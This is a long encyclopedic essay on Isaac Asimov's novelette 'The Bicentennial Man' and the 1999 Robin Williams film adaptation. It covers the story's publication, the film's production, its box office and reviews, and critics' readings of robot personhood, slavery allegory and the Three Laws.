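# Bicentennial Man: Asimov's robot who seeks to be human, on the page and on screen

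## What is Bicentennial Man, and how was it made and received?

*Bicentennial Man* is a 1999 American science-fiction film directed by Chris Columbus. Robin Williams plays Andrew, a household robot who spends two hundred years becoming human, first in body and finally in law. Nicholas Kazan based his screenplay on "The Bicentennial Man", a novelette (a long short story) that Isaac Asimov published in 1976, and *The Positronic Man*, a 1992 novel by Asimov and Robert Silverberg. The film did badly with critics and earned less than it cost, but philosophers and lawyers use Andrew as a test case for whether a machine could be a person. Most of the philosophers argue from the novelette, which differs from the film in ways that matter to their arguments.

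### The story and the Three Laws

The film begins in 2005, when Richard Martin, a rich Californian, brings home an NDR-114 robot to cook, clean and mind the children. His younger daughter, Amanda, mispronounces "android" as "Andrew", which becomes the robot's name. Andrew calls her Little Miss and her father Sir. After he breaks her glass figurine, he carves her a new one from wood, and Richard sees that he can create. The manufacturer, NorthAm Robotics, regards this as a fault and offers to scrap him. Richard takes him home and teaches him instead, and Andrew makes a fortune from clocks. When he offers that fortune for his freedom, Richard is hurt and frees him but makes him leave the house. The two make peace only at Richard's deathbed. Andrew then searches for years for another robot like himself, which leads him to Rupert Burns, an inventor who gives him a human face and later a nervous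 system and artificial organs. Andrew falls in love with Portia, Amanda's granddaughter. The World Congress, which decides whether he counts as human, turns him down because he cannot die, so he has Rupert alter his body to age. In 2205 the Congress declares him human, and he dies during the broadcast with Portia in the next bed.

The novelette has the same outline but no romance and no Portia. It opens close to the end, with Andrew asking a robot surgeon for an operation that will eventually kill him, then goes back two centuries. His allies are Little Miss's son and grandson, who are lawyers, and he spends much of the story at odds with his manufacturer, called U.S. Robots and Mechanical Men in this version. A court frees him. In the film Richard does, although the film synopsis in *Bicentennial Man Production Information*, Touchstone Pictures' press notes, also has a court free him. In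 the novelette, the World Legislature rules on his humanity, and his last thought is of Little Miss.

In every version, Andrew starts out under the Three Laws of Robotics. Asimov first set them down in "Runaround", a story in the March 1942 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, according to *Slouching Toward You Soon*, Pinkerton's newspaper column about the film. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. The Second requires it to follow any human's orders unless doing so would break the First. The Third requires it to preserve its own existence unless that would break either of the other two.

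The ranking of the laws largely determines what a robot does. Early in the film, Richard's elder daughter, Grace, tells Andrew to jump from an upstairs window. The fall may wreck him, but the Second Law, which requires him to obey humans, outranks the Third, which requires him to protect himself. No human would be hurt, so the First Law doesn't override the order, and he jumps.

The Laws are built into the robot's positronic brain, the fictional device that gives Asimov's robots their minds. Asimov named it after the positron, a particle discovered in 1932, and never explained how the device would work. The plot depends on its makers being unable to predict it fully. *Paradoxes of Transrobotism* (Kowalczyk, 2018), a scholarly article on the film, traces Andrew's gifts in the novelette and the novel to an error in the brain's "positronic pathways". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry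 on *Bicentennial Man* gives a similar explanation for the film, in which the factory fitted the wrong brain unit by mistake.

### From a failed anthology to a novel

In January 1975, eighteen months before the bicentennial of the United States, the organisers of an anthology invited Asimov to contribute a story. They planned a very limited edition featuring ten leading science-fiction writers, and asked only that each story could seem to have grown out of the phrase "The Bicentennial Man". According to Touchstone Pictures, which draws on Asimov's own account, he finished before the April deadline, but his story was nearly twice the requested length. It was the longest piece he had written in seventeen years, apart from novels. After the anthology fell through, Judy-Lynn del Rey took the story for her own anthology, *Stellar Science Fiction #2*, which appeared in February 1976. She made small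 changes to the text, which Asimov reversed when he included the novelette in a collection of his own that year.

Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" won the 1977 Hugo Award for best novelette, ahead of two stories by John Varley and one by Ursula K. Le Guin, according to The Hugo Awards' *1977 Hugo Awards* page. From the Heart of Europe's blog post *Houston, Houston, Do You Read? and The Bicentennial Man* counts it as one of only two works of written fiction to win both the Hugo and the Nebula that year. The Science Fiction Writers of America (SFWA) had first given the Nebula to Le Guin for "The Diary of the Rose", but she refused it because the organisation had revoked the membership of the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, as she later recalled in The Paris Review. The award then went to Asimov, who was toastmaster at the New York banquet, according to SFWA's *1976 Nebula Awards* page.

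The novel came out in London in October 1992, six months after Asimov's death. It expands the novelette to 223 pages without changing the course of the story. Much of the new material is background, including Andrew's awkward early days with the Martins and a history of the robot industry that ties him to Asimov's other robot stories. The manufacturer discontinues his line and moves toward central control of its robots to prevent another Andrew. Kowalczyk finds that both the novelette and the novel put the intellectual side of the story ahead of the emotional side. Kazan's screenplay reversed that emphasis.

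### Making the film

Asimov sold the screen rights in November 1986 to Neal Miller, a Chicago producer who had read the novelette on a friend's suggestion. The project was inactive for years, until the producers Gail Katz and Wolfgang Petersen read the story and, together with Laurence Mark, hired Kazan to write the screenplay. Katz told the studio's publicists that Kazan had captured Asimov's story and "actually went beyond it in terms of also creating a love story". The love story is the largest change to Asimov's material, and much of the later argument about the film is about it. Katz said the screenplay also attracted Williams and Columbus, who had made the hit comedy *Mrs. Doubtfire* together in 1993.

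To cover two centuries, the film needed "seven distinct futures", Columbus told the Los Angeles Times in *How ‘Bicentennial Man’ Survived Near-Death Experience*, and the first budget for them was "some insane amount of money". Joe Roth, the chairman of Disney's film studio, made him cut nearly $20 million. Columbus saved money by moving scenes indoors, where he didn't need futuristic cars, parking meters and traffic lights. Disney wanted further cuts, and Columbus refused. In the autumn of 1998, with the budget past $100 million, the studio stopped the production, and Columbus watched crews tear down sets on Treasure Island in San Francisco Bay that they had just spent weeks building.

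A competitor, Columbia's parent company Sony Pictures, rescued the film. Roth telephoned John Calley, who ran Sony Pictures, and Calley agreed to pay half the cost in return for overseas distribution. The two studios announced the partnership in March 1999, the same week filming began in San Francisco, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney, Columbia to Team on ‘Bicentennial Man’*. The film's final cost remains uncertain. Columbus would not discuss it, the Los Angeles Times put it at more than $100 million, and the box-office database The Numbers lists $90 million on its page *Bicentennial Man*.

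For the first half of the film, Williams wore a robot suit that weighed about 35 pounds. Steve Johnson's effects company, XFX, built it from more than 250 pieces, assembled into 30 wearable parts. Williams could move the jaw himself, while two puppeteers worked the blinking eyes and the eyebrows by remote control. He discussed with them when the robot should look surprised or smile slightly. One of the puppeteers, Chris Nelson, said people on the production kept asking whether just about anybody could have been inside the mask. He answered that Williams "reads through" the plastic, and some of the hostile reviewers agreed. Williams said that studio executives mistook the robot for computer animation when they first saw footage.

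The production designer, Norman Reynolds, kept the film's future modest. He added a second deck to the Golden Gate Bridge and rebuilt the Martins' kitchen four or five times as the story moved through the decades. The grandest set was the World Congress, whose interior took three months to build. The effects house Dream Quest spent another twelve weeks on a 1/48-scale model of the exterior.

### Box office and critics

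Disney opened the film in 2,518 American cinemas on 17 December 1999. According to The Numbers, it took $8.2 million that weekend, ranking fifth, and finished with $58.2 million domestically and $29.2 million abroad. The total of $87.4 million was less than the production budget of at least $90 million. The shortfall from the theatrical run was far bigger than the difference between those figures, because cinemas keep a large share of ticket sales and the production budget excludes advertising.

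Critics were unenthusiastic about *Bicentennial Man*. In November 2026, 37% of the 94 reviews on its Rotten Tomatoes page were favourable. Its Metacritic score, which IMDb reproduces, was an average of 42 out of 100 from 31 reviews, with individual scores ranging from 20 to 75. These figures suggest a lukewarm response more than a furious one, but a count *Variety* made at the time looks worse, with 20 negative reviews, 13 mixed and three positive, as Pinkerton reported. The film's makeup was nominated for an Academy Award but lost to *Topsy-Turvy*. Williams was nominated for Worst Actor at the Razzies, the mock awards for bad films, but lost to Adam Sandler.

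Audiences disagreed. CinemaScore, a firm that polls people as they leave the cinema, recorded an average grade of A−.

Roger Ebert of the *Chicago Sun-Times* made the best-known case against the film and gave it two stars out of four. He wrote that he was really enjoying it at the sixty-minute mark. He thought the early comedy worked because it is funny to see a machine's rules override a man's free will. A machine that turns into a man has no free will to lose, so the comedy stops working at about the point where Williams climbs out of the suit. Ebert thought the film lost its ideas there too. He had seen the makings of a film about self-determination and about a being with a man's intelligence and none of a man's rights. Instead, he got a string of slow scenes about love and death. He called the film "too timid, too eager to please", a verdict that SlashFilm's *Robin Williams' Isaac Asimov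 Movie Has An Unfortunately Low Rotten Tomatoes Score* quotes with approval.

Other reviewers saw the same break in the middle of the film. The Harvard Crimson's *Bicentennial Man* (1999), a fairly friendly review, complained that the tearjerking takes over just as Asimov's larger ideas begin to emerge. Empire's *Bicentennial Man Review* called Williams dignified behind the mask but mawkish once he has skin, and described the film as "Sci-fi at its sappiest". One weakness in Ebert's complaint is that the half he wrote off includes both hearings before the World Congress, where the film argues most openly about rights.

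Stephen Holden of the *New York Times* objected to the premise itself. He could believe in a machine that claims human qualities, but doubted that a robot trying to be human would choose to die. Clark quoted the remark and agreed with it in *Bicentennial Man* (1999), a post to an internet mailing list on the day of the film's release. Holden's objection is broader than the charge of sentimentality, since it would also apply to Asimov's novelette. The critic for The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction complained that the action hardly leaves one family's enormous estate and that two hundred years of history barely affect it. Even in a warm review, *Time-Traveling With Robin Williams, Robot* (1999), the Los Angeles Times critic found the film affecting but wished for a more modest scale and called its unblemished paradise almost laughably gaudy.

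The film's defenders answered that Disney had sold it as the wrong kind of film. Bertoldo (1999), reviewing it for the website Film Threat, called the advertising misguided because the trailers took their jokes from the first half. Like Ebert, he saw two films in one, but he preferred the second. He found the comedy dull and thought the "real movie" began when Andrew got his human face. Savlov (1999) told readers of the *Austin Chronicle* to ignore the misdirection, since the film was "hardly a comedy" and closer to a meditation on life. The strongest defence came from the Australian critic Adrian Martin, who argued in December 1999 that science-fiction fables are hard to film because they skip across long stretches of time, while film needs solid detail. He thought this one succeeded by sketching its future lightly and giving both of Andrew's great loves the same face (Embeth Davidtz plays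 the adult Amanda and Portia). On this reading, the film is mainly about ageing and death, and robotics comes second.

Later opinion of the film remains unsettled. Digital Trends' *Bicentennial Man at 25* (2024) argues that critics never understood what the film was trying to be, and praises its relationships. But it doubts that Andrew's change is the triumph the film presents, since he gives up almost everything that made him unusual. Apple TV's *Bicentennial Man* page still markets the film as "a delightfully heartwarming comedy".

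The misleading trailers may well have kept some people away, and perhaps drew in others who expected another *Mrs. Doubtfire*. They do not explain the reviews well, because critics saw the whole film and most objected to its sentiment, which the trailers had left out. They also do not fit the audience's A− grade, since people who had paid for a comedy and got a two-hour drama dwelling on death should have graded the film lower.

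A likelier reason for the gap is that CinemaScore polls people who bought a ticket for the opening, and anyone who did so for a Columbus and Williams film at Christmas probably liked the kind of work they do, whereas critics go because an editor sends them. Columbus told the Los Angeles Times that he had stopped reading his reviews because they would convince him a film was finished, and then the public would prove him wrong, as it had with *Home Alone*. *Bicentennial Man* drew a smaller audience than *Home Alone*, but those who saw it may have recommended it. According to The Numbers, it took slightly more on its third weekend than on its first, although that was the New Year holiday, which helps most films. The wider audience since then has been less enthusiastic. On Rotten Tomatoes, where anyone can leave a rating at any time, the audience score is 59% from more than 250,000 ratings, which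 is 22 points above the critics' score but well below what an A− would suggest.

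## What makes Andrew human, in his own eyes and in the law's?

Andrew builds his claim to be human in the same order in the novelette and the film. He creates, earns money, asks for his freedom, rebuilds his body, petitions for legal recognition and finally arranges to die. The film changes who decides at each point, and why. In *The Semisesquicentennial Man*, an essay for the novelette's fiftieth anniversary, Liptak reports that Robert Silverberg thought about half of the script was faithful to the novel he had based on Asimov's story.

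### The carvings and the money

In Asimov's *The Bicentennial Man*, Little Miss envies her sister's new pendant and, having only a piece of wood, orders Andrew to carve her one. Her father, Gerald Martin, whom Andrew calls Sir, can't believe a robot made it. He asks where the design came from, and Andrew says it is a geometric pattern that fits the grain of the wood. The next day Sir gives him a bigger piece and tells him to make anything he wants. Before long Andrew is building desks instead of waiting at table. He says he enjoys the work. When Sir questions the word, Andrew explains that the work makes the circuits of his brain flow more easily, which fits the way he has heard Sir use "enjoy", but he doesn't claim that the feeling is the same.

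The manufacturer's chief robopsychologist, Merton Mansky, cannot really explain Andrew. He says the mathematics of positronic pathways allows only approximate solutions, and that the company has been experimenting with generalised pathways. He calls Andrew "the luck of the draw" and doubts he could make another. Over the years he asks nine times to have Andrew back for study. Meanwhile, the company moves to precise pathways that keep later robots to their jobs.

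The film's Mansky runs the company and is less curious. His executives see Andrew, in Touchstone Pictures' words, as an appliance "showing signs of mechanical failure, interpreted as eccentricity". Sir answers this well in the novelette when he points out that Andrew does all his assigned work perfectly and also carves. An accident of wiring may explain Andrew's talent, but it doesn't make the carvings any worse, and human talent isn't designed either. The film also gives upbringing a larger role. Richard tutors Andrew and teaches him his own skills, which is why Andrew becomes a clockmaker more than a carpenter, as the fan-written site TV Tropes points out.

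Andrew's talent changes his position mostly because people will pay for it. In the novelette, Little Miss objects when her father gives the carvings away, and says buyers should pay "for the artist". Andrew has to look up the word "artist". By the time Sir consults a lawyer, the work has brought in $200,000, and Sir has put half of it in an account in Andrew's name. The lawyer knows of no precedent, but suggests a trust and otherwise advises Sir to do nothing until somebody sues.

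Andrew understands how weak this arrangement is. When Sir tells him that the money was always his, he answers that it was his only by Sir's "voluntary act", since the law would probably have let Sir keep everything. Andrew is no more secure in the film, where Richard manages the fortune he earns from his clocks because robots have no rights under the law.

### Buying freedom

In the novelette, Andrew offers Sir nearly $600,000 for his freedom. Sir flushes and walks out. After Little Miss persuades him, he warns Andrew that a court might refuse the request, notice the money, and rule that a robot cannot earn any. Andrew replies that even the chance of freedom is worth the money.

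Opponents bring a class action to keep Andrew from being freed. Their attorney's only argument is that the word "freedom" has no meaning when applied to a robot, because only a human being can be free. Little Miss answers that the family owes Andrew far more than he owes them. She says they would lose nothing by freeing him, since he would go on serving them anyway, and that freedom would mean everything to him. The judge asks Andrew what more he could do if he were free. Andrew says perhaps nothing more, but he would do it with greater joy. He adds that only someone who wishes for freedom can be free, and that he wishes for it.

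That persuades the judge. He rules that nobody may refuse freedom to a thing whose mind is "advanced enough to grasp the concept" and to want it, and the World Court upholds him. Flesh, ancestry and feelings other than that wish don't matter to the test, and Andrew passes it by speaking in court. Little Miss had already responded to the doubt that a robot's words can show what it feels, telling her father that she didn't know what Andrew felt inside, but she didn't know what her father felt inside either.

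The ruling frees Andrew only in part. It ends Sir's ownership but keeps Sir legally responsible for him, and it leaves the Three Laws in his brain, so strangers can still give him orders. The World Legislature restricts orders that harm robots only after two strangers nearly make him take himself apart, and the penalties are weak.

In the novelette, Sir accepts Andrew's payment for his freedom. He says he doesn't want the "damned money" and will take it only because Andrew won't feel free otherwise. Gunn (2023), in *The Bicentennial Man by Isaac Asimov*, correctly writes that Andrew buys his freedom, but other summaries have Sir refuse payment.

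The film has no court case, and Richard won't take the money. "You wanted freedom," he says as he sends Andrew away. "You must accept the consequences." Jason Ellis quotes the line in a 2011 essay for a cancelled guide to science-fiction film adaptations, and TV Tropes also lists the banishment as a change from the novelette's court case. Touchstone's synopsis, dated sixteen days before the release, describes a court ruling that isn't in the film. Its wording closely follows Asimov's judge, so the publicist may have been working from an older script or from the novelette itself. The difference matters legally because the judge's ruling would also cover the next robot that asked for its freedom, whereas Richard frees only Andrew.

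### A body like anyone else's

In the novelette, Andrew gets his first humanlike body through a legal argument. Paul Martin, Little Miss's grandson and Andrew's lawyer, tells U.S. Robots that Andrew's personality resides in his positronic brain, which therefore owns the rest of his body. Because the company insists on replacing any robot more than twenty-five years old, Paul argues that the brain is entitled to a replacement body, and he requests one that looks human. The company gives in when he threatens to sue.

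Andrew then begins to study his own body. He designs a chamber that lets him draw energy from food instead of an atomic cell, and goes on to design other organs. These organs also work in people. By then Paul has artificial eyes, and Alvin Magdescu, the company's director of research, lives to ninety-four with devices that replace his liver and kidneys. Andrew can now say that some of his organs are identical to those inside human beings.

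His lawyers turn this into a lawsuit that they mean to lose. They argue that a man with a prosthetic heart is no longer human, so nobody has to pay the debts owed to him. They appeal each defeat in a way that forces the next court to rule more broadly, and after years and millions of dollars the World Court decides that a human body remains human no matter how many artificial parts it has. The case also wins over the public, because everyone hopes for an artificial organ if it will keep them alive.

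The victory helps Andrew less than he expects. The ruling means that a human being cannot lose human status by having artificial parts, but not that a machine can gain it by having humanlike ones. Artificial organs blur the line between human and machine everywhere except at the brain, which the court has kept as its criterion. A human brain is made of living cells, while Andrew's is made of platinum and iridium. Paul had won Andrew a body by arguing that the brain is the real Andrew, and the same idea now counts against Andrew's claim to be human.

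Andrew suggests defining a brain by what it does, so that anything "capable of a certain level of thought" would qualify. Chee Li-hsing, the legislator who supports him, says this won't work because people who want a barrier will point out that Andrew's brain was built while theirs developed, and that difference will be enough for them. She thinks the majority are acting on an antipathy they won't admit to.

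The film tells this part of the story more quickly. Andrew designs the organs, and Rupert Burns fits them along with a nervous system that lets Andrew taste food and make love. Embeth Davidtz, who plays Portia, described the result in the press notes as something man-made that "then becomes self-made". But the chairman of the World Congress still tells Andrew that he is "something else, something artificial", in dialogue that Kowalczyk quotes.

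### Why he wants it

When the novelette's Andrew first asks for legal recognition, he has little left to gain in daily life. He has just spent five years on the Moon in charge of twenty human scientists, none of whom questioned his orders. His lawyer tells him he is already human de facto, or in practice, but Andrew wants to be human de jure, or in law. Li-hsing asks what rights he could want that he doesn't already have, and he names the right to life. The state can execute a human being only after due process, but a person in authority can have a robot dismantled just by ordering it. She warns him that if he presses his case, people may decide that dismantling him is the easiest way to resolve it.

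Legal protection can't be his whole motive, though, because he eventually gives up his life to gain the status that was supposed to protect him. In the same conversation, he admits to Li-hsing, "The truth is I want to be a man," and he has wanted this through six generations of human beings. Asimov never explains the wish further.

In the film, Portia tells Andrew that if they are together "we'll never be accepted", and Kowalczyk infers that their relationship drives him to petition the Congress. When she announces her engagement to another man and Andrew responds with perfect courtesy, she tells him to stop being so deferential. She says that sometimes "it's important to do the wrong thing", because that is how people find out what they feel. By her standard of what makes someone human, Andrew's courtesy holds him back and his jealousy is progress. He had already found his composure painful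 when Little Miss died, and thought it cruel that Portia could cry while he could not.

Marriage isn't Andrew's only motive in the film either. At the second hearing, decades later, he says that he wants recognition "not for acclaim, not for approval" but for the simple truth of it. The love story gives him a practical reason to go to the Congress, but his underlying wish, as in the novelette, is for the law to recognize what he already believes about himself.

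### Choosing to die

In the film, the chairman of the World Congress justifies the first refusal by arguing that people can tolerate an immortal machine, but that an immortal human would cause too much jealousy and anger. Andrew eventually has Rupert give him blood that will make his body age. "I would rather die as a man," he says, "than live for all eternity as a machine."

In the novelette, it is Andrew's own theory that the legislators' antipathy comes from his immortality. None of them raises it as an objection, though Gunn's summary says they refuse him because of it. Andrew tells Li-hsing that people care whether a brain must die, not really what it is made of. Human brain cells must die even if surgeons replace every other organ, he argues, and people can bear their own mortality only as long as everyone shares it. So he has already had a surgeon connect his brain in a way that slowly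 drains it, leaving him about a year to live. Li-hsing says that it won't work and begs him to reverse it.

Andrew's theory is about what other people can tolerate. It predicts their response well, but it is a poor definition of a person. In the novelette, U.S. Robots recalls ordinary robots after twenty-five years at most, and nobody suggests that this makes them human. A woman would also still be a person if doctors found a way to stop her ageing. In the film, treatments make Portia look fifty when she is seventy-five, and nobody questions her status. Andrew has the same memories and wishes before and after the operation, so if he is a person afterwards, he was presumably one already.

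Asimov's narrator explains the change in the vote in a similar way. Nothing Andrew did before had swayed people, but this "sacrifice was too great to be rejected". They may be persuaded by seeing him give up centuries of life for the right to be one of them, rather than by his mortality itself.

There is a more serious case for mortality, but it concerns what makes a life good. Liptak thinks the novelette concludes that life is special because it ends, at least in the society Asimov imagines. In the film, Portia holds a similar view. She is tired of her prolonged life and tells Andrew that people are "meant to be here for a certain time and then pass on". Her view gives him a private reason to age, whatever the Congress decides. Kowalczyk bases his reading of the film on this view. He sees the film as a rejection of transhumanism, a movement that hopes to use technology to end ageing and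 extend human abilities, because Andrew starts with much of what transhumanists want and gives it up for family, love and a natural death. Someone could accept all of this and still think the Congress was wrong to refuse Andrew the first time.

Others doubt that becoming human is worth what Andrew gives up. Robert Bradbury, writing to a mailing list three days after the film opened, thought its ending depended on the idea that being human was "somehow better". In the novelette, Magdescu raises the same objection when Andrew lets him see that he means to turn himself into a man. Magdescu calls it "a puny ambition" and tells him, "You're better than a man." He thinks Andrew has declined since choosing an organic body. Andrew replies only that his brain has not suffered, and he doesn't answer when Magdescu asks why he keeps playing games with his body. The robot surgeon in the opening scene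 doesn't share Andrew's ambition. Asked whether it would be better to be a man, he says he would like to be a better surgeon, and for that he would need to be a more advanced robot.

Magdescu's objection is strong if we consider only what Andrew can do. He gives up a body that might have lasted for centuries, and at first his new digestion can manage only olive oil. But Andrew never says that humans are superior. He wants to belong among the people he has lived with, and being better than they are doesn't help. Chang (2024), in *Perceiving the Human through the Nonhuman*, also notes how many benefits Andrew gives up, and concludes that we can learn more from his story about what is authentically human than about the status of robots.

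In the novelette, Andrew lives to enjoy his legal recognition as human. He shakes the World President's hand and thinks, with some desperation, that he is a man. In the film, according to Kowalczyk, he dies seconds before the announcement. Portia insists that he already knew the answer.

### A civil rights story?

Ellis reads both works as civil rights allegories. He compares the novelette to the autobiographies of Olaudah Equiano, Frederick Douglass and Booker T. Washington, all of whom had been enslaved. Like the heroes of such books, Andrew becomes aware of his condition, tries to buy his freedom with money from his own work, discovers on the Moon that people can treat him differently, and demands to know why he lacks the rights of others. Ellis also finds a parallel for Andrew's carving. Thomas Jefferson wrote that he had never seen "even an elementary trait of painting or sculpture"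 among enslaved people. Formerly enslaved writers disproved his low opinion of their minds with their narratives, much as Andrew disproves a low opinion of his own mind by carving wood.

Liptak doubts that Asimov had slavery in mind. He sees the robots simply as workers and servants in a version of comfortable post-war America. He may be right about what inspired the robot stories in general, but in this one Andrew asks the judge, "Would you wish to be a slave, Your Honor?" Asimov plainly wanted readers to make the comparison, at least during the trial.

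The comparison with slavery fails at the end of the story. Enslaved people were human beings whose rights others withheld, and they did not have to alter their bodies to become human. A story in which the excluded party must grow steadily more like the people excluding him, and then die, is an uncomfortable model for civil rights. The title of a law review article on the film, *Bicentennial Man – The New Millennium Assimilationism and the Foreigner Among Us* (Buckner Inniss, 2002), uses the word "assimilationism" for that kind of acceptance. Ellis objects more mildly that both works oversimplify the difficulties people of colour have faced in winning equal rights and acceptance.

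Ellis argues that the film moves the allegory from slavery to marriage. Asimov published the novelette nine years after *Loving v. Virginia*, the 1967 ruling in which the US Supreme Court struck down bans on interracial marriage, but he did not take up the subject. The film took it up three years after the Defense of Marriage Act of 1996 allowed American states to ignore same-sex marriages from other states. Ellis, writing while that law was still in force, called the film prophetic in this respect, the only one in which he thinks it succeeds.

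Otherwise Ellis finds the film's victories "not convincingly hard-won". When Richard sends Andrew away, Andrew could have been as stranded as the freed people whom plantation owners evicted after the Civil War, but he copes easily. The film leaves out the attack by the two strangers, the rooms are spotless, and the director quickly defuses any conflict. Ellis also finds the cast strangely white for this subject. He counts only two prominent characters of colour, a jazz singer and the president of the World Congress who finally grants Andrew's request.

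John Clute's entry on the film in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction is harsher. He notes that almost as soon as Andrew is freed, he builds himself a tasteful bungalow on the family's private beach, and that whenever a villain of sorts appears, the heroes defeat him with "superior financial resources".

The complaint about safety is fair, but the one about money applies to the novelette too. Asimov's Andrew is rich for most of his life. Paul reminds U.S. Robots that his client is wealthy and can afford to fight for centuries. Andrew later uses his patents to force the company to operate on him, and the prosthetic heart case costs millions. A poor robot would have failed in either version. The novelette's victories feel harder won because other people also make sacrifices for them. Li-hsing warns Andrew at the start that she will drop him if he endangers her career, but she stays with him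 anyway, and by the final vote she knows that she will lose her seat.

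## Do the Three Laws of Robotics hold in the story?

In the novelette, the court frees Andrew from his owner but not from the Three Laws. Ellis points out that a judge can remove the owner's property rights but not the Laws. When Little Miss reassures Sir that the Laws still hold, he asks, "Then how is he free?" Andrew replies that human beings have laws that bind them too. His answer is fair for the First Law, since human law also forbids people to injure each other, but it works badly for the Second. No human law makes a citizen obey every stranger he meets, and a citizen who thinks a law unjust can break it and take the punishment.

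The Laws constrain Andrew strictly when he is young and less so as he ages, mostly because they depend on words such as "harm", "human being" and "existence", which the robots have to interpret. The film spends less time on the Laws. Andrew presents them to the Martins in a light show that frightens the girls, and Kowalczyk finds that the film hardly reflects on them seriously after that.

### Orders and self-defence

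In the novelette, the earliest test of the Laws in Andrew's life is a squabble over housework. Miss and Little Miss want Andrew to play, but he says an earlier order from Sir must come first. Miss argues that her father only said he hoped Andrew would do the cleaning. "That's not much of an order," she says. "I order you." She gets her way, and Sir doesn't mind. Orders evidently vary in strength, so a firm one from a child can outweigh a mild one from the owner. Anybody can give them, because the Second Law covers orders from any human being.

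In the film, Grace uses the same power to make Andrew jump from the window. Her father, Richard, then tells both girls that Andrew is not a person, but that the family will treat him as one "as a matter of principle". This rule doesn't change Andrew's brain, so he would still have to jump if a visitor told him to. Richard protects Andrew by restraining the people who can give him orders, but he has authority only over his own household.

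In the novelette, no rule stops people from ordering Andrew to harm himself. Lost on his way to the town library, he asks two young men for directions. They recognise him as the free robot, order him to take off his clothes and stand on his head, and, when he falls over, tell him to lie where he is. They talk about taking him apart, decide that they would need tools, and then think of ordering him to do it himself. Little Miss's son George arrives before they give the order.

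The Three Laws leave Andrew no defence against the men. He can't refuse their orders, because his duty to obey outranks his duty to protect himself. The Second Law makes an exception only for orders that would harm a human being, and destroying a robot harms no human being. They have told him to lie still, so he can't run away or even signal to George when he sees him coming. He can't fight them off either, because he might injure them, and the First Law outranks the other two. In Asimov's story, Andrew's freedom makes things worse. One of the men points out that they are "not damaging property", since nobody owns Andrew, whereas an ordinary robot would have had an owner who could complain.

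George rescues Andrew with a bluff. He announces that the men are threatening his life and orders Andrew to move toward them, and they run. Andrew says afterwards that he couldn't have hurt them, because he could see that they weren't attacking George. He might have acted if George had been in real danger, but he could never have done so to protect himself.

George later takes the matter to the public, telling a convention of news editors that because the Second Law outranks the Third, any human being can order any robot to destroy itself "for any reason, or for no reason". He would leave the Three Laws unchanged, but he asks humans to accept "a law or two to protect robots", so that nobody may order a robot to harm itself unless human safety absolutely requires it. The World Legislature passes a weak version, and George's son Paul warns Andrew that it is mostly unenforceable. It resembles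 Richard's household rule, extended to the whole world, and like that rule it works only when people choose to keep it.

In later life, Andrew no longer does whatever he is told. When Magdescu advises against the operation on his body, telling him to "Remain as you are," Andrew replies that Magdescu has no choice but to go ahead. Li-hsing tells him to let his life be, but he continues his campaign. He presumably takes both remarks as advice. Nobody gives him a harsh order in those years, so the story doesn't show whether he would still have to obey one, as he did when a bully made him lie down.

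### What counts as harm, and to whom

The novelette's opening scene tests the First Law. Andrew asks a robot surgeon to perform an operation that will kill him, because he trusts no human surgeon's skill or intentions. The robot takes him for a man, calls him "sir" and refuses, because the operation would plainly damage the patient. Andrew answers that the surgeon must not inflict damage on a human being, "but I, too, am a robot", so the First Law does not apply. He then orders the surgeon to operate, and the surgeon obeys, because a firm order from someone who looks so much like a man is enough to trigger the Second Law.

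The First Law lets the robot surgeon cut Andrew only if he is a robot, but the surgeon has a duty to obey him only if he is human. The Laws don't define a human being, so the surgeon goes by Andrew's appearance, which still influences him after Andrew tells him the truth. The robots on the Moon make the same judgement and defer to Andrew as they would to a man. If the World Legislature had already declared Andrew human, the First Law would have stopped any robot surgeon who knew it from operating. The film avoids this puzzle because Rupert Burns, who makes Andrew mortal, is human and not bound by the Laws.

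Andrew's own idea of harm also changes. When Paul asks him to agree to threaten U.S. Robots with a lawsuit to get Andrew an android body, Andrew hesitates for a full minute. He tells himself that he would be approving of lies, blackmail and the humiliation of a human being, but not of physical harm. Years later he pressures the company himself and feels almost no inhibition, because he has begun to reason that what looks like cruelty might be kindness in the long run. By then the First Law restrains him only from what he judges to be harmful on balance, and a robot with worse judgement could excuse a great deal of harm by the same reasoning.

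The film's hardest case for the Three Laws comes in its last minutes, just after Andrew dies, when Portia, old and on life support in the next bed, asks the nurse to switch off the machine. The nurse is Galatea, once Rupert's household robot and now an android. She does it with tears in her eyes and repeats Andrew's old phrase, "One is glad to be of service" (quoted on Moviefone's *Bicentennial Man (1999)* page). Ellis calls this a "gross violation", and Clute objects that the violation of the First Law goes "uncommented upon" and thinks the film-makers had by then abandoned any attempt at science-fiction argument.

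Ellis writes that Portia orders Galatea to switch off the machine, but the order doesn't excuse Galatea, because the Second Law makes an exception for orders that would harm a human being. A better defence, which neither critic considers, is that switching off the machine does Portia no harm. Many doctors and courts accept that a patient may refuse treatment that is keeping her alive, and Portia has already told Andrew that people are meant to pass on. If her death is not a harm to her, the First Law doesn't apply and the Second obliges Galatea to obey. If it is a harm, Galatea must refuse and must also stop anybody else from switching off the machine, since the First Law forbids harm through inaction too.

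Kowalczyk instead thinks Galatea breaks the First Law consciously, and links the breach to the independence she has gained since Andrew removed her "personality chip". On his reading, her freedom to disobey goes together with Portia's freedom to die. That suits the film's sympathies, but Galatea calls what she is doing service, which counts against his reading unless she means it ironically. The defence that Portia comes to no harm fits Galatea's line better and keeps the scene consistent with the Laws, though Clute is right that nobody on screen offers that defence.

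### Choosing death under the Third Law

Clute also accuses the film's Andrew of "explicitly violating the Third Law" when he has Rupert make him mortal. In the novelette, Li-hsing makes the same charge to Andrew, who denies it. He says he had to choose between the death of his body and "the death of my aspirations and desires". He reasons that the second would have been the greater death, so choosing it to keep his body alive would have broken the Law.

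This argument has some merit. Paul had argued long before that Andrew's body is only a possession of his brain, and Andrew has since replaced the body without ceasing to exist. If his existence is more than a working body, perhaps it includes what he cares about. But the operation drains his positronic brain, which by Paul's argument is Andrew himself, and his aspirations will end when the brain does. Andrew also weakens his case a moment later, when he tells Li-hsing that even if the sacrifice fails to make him human, it will be worth it because it will "bring an end to striving". Someone content for his striving to end is not trying to keep his aspirations alive. Andrew has replaced a duty to protect his existence with a duty to make it worthwhile, which is a reasonable aim for a person but is more a way around the Third Law than an interpretation of it.

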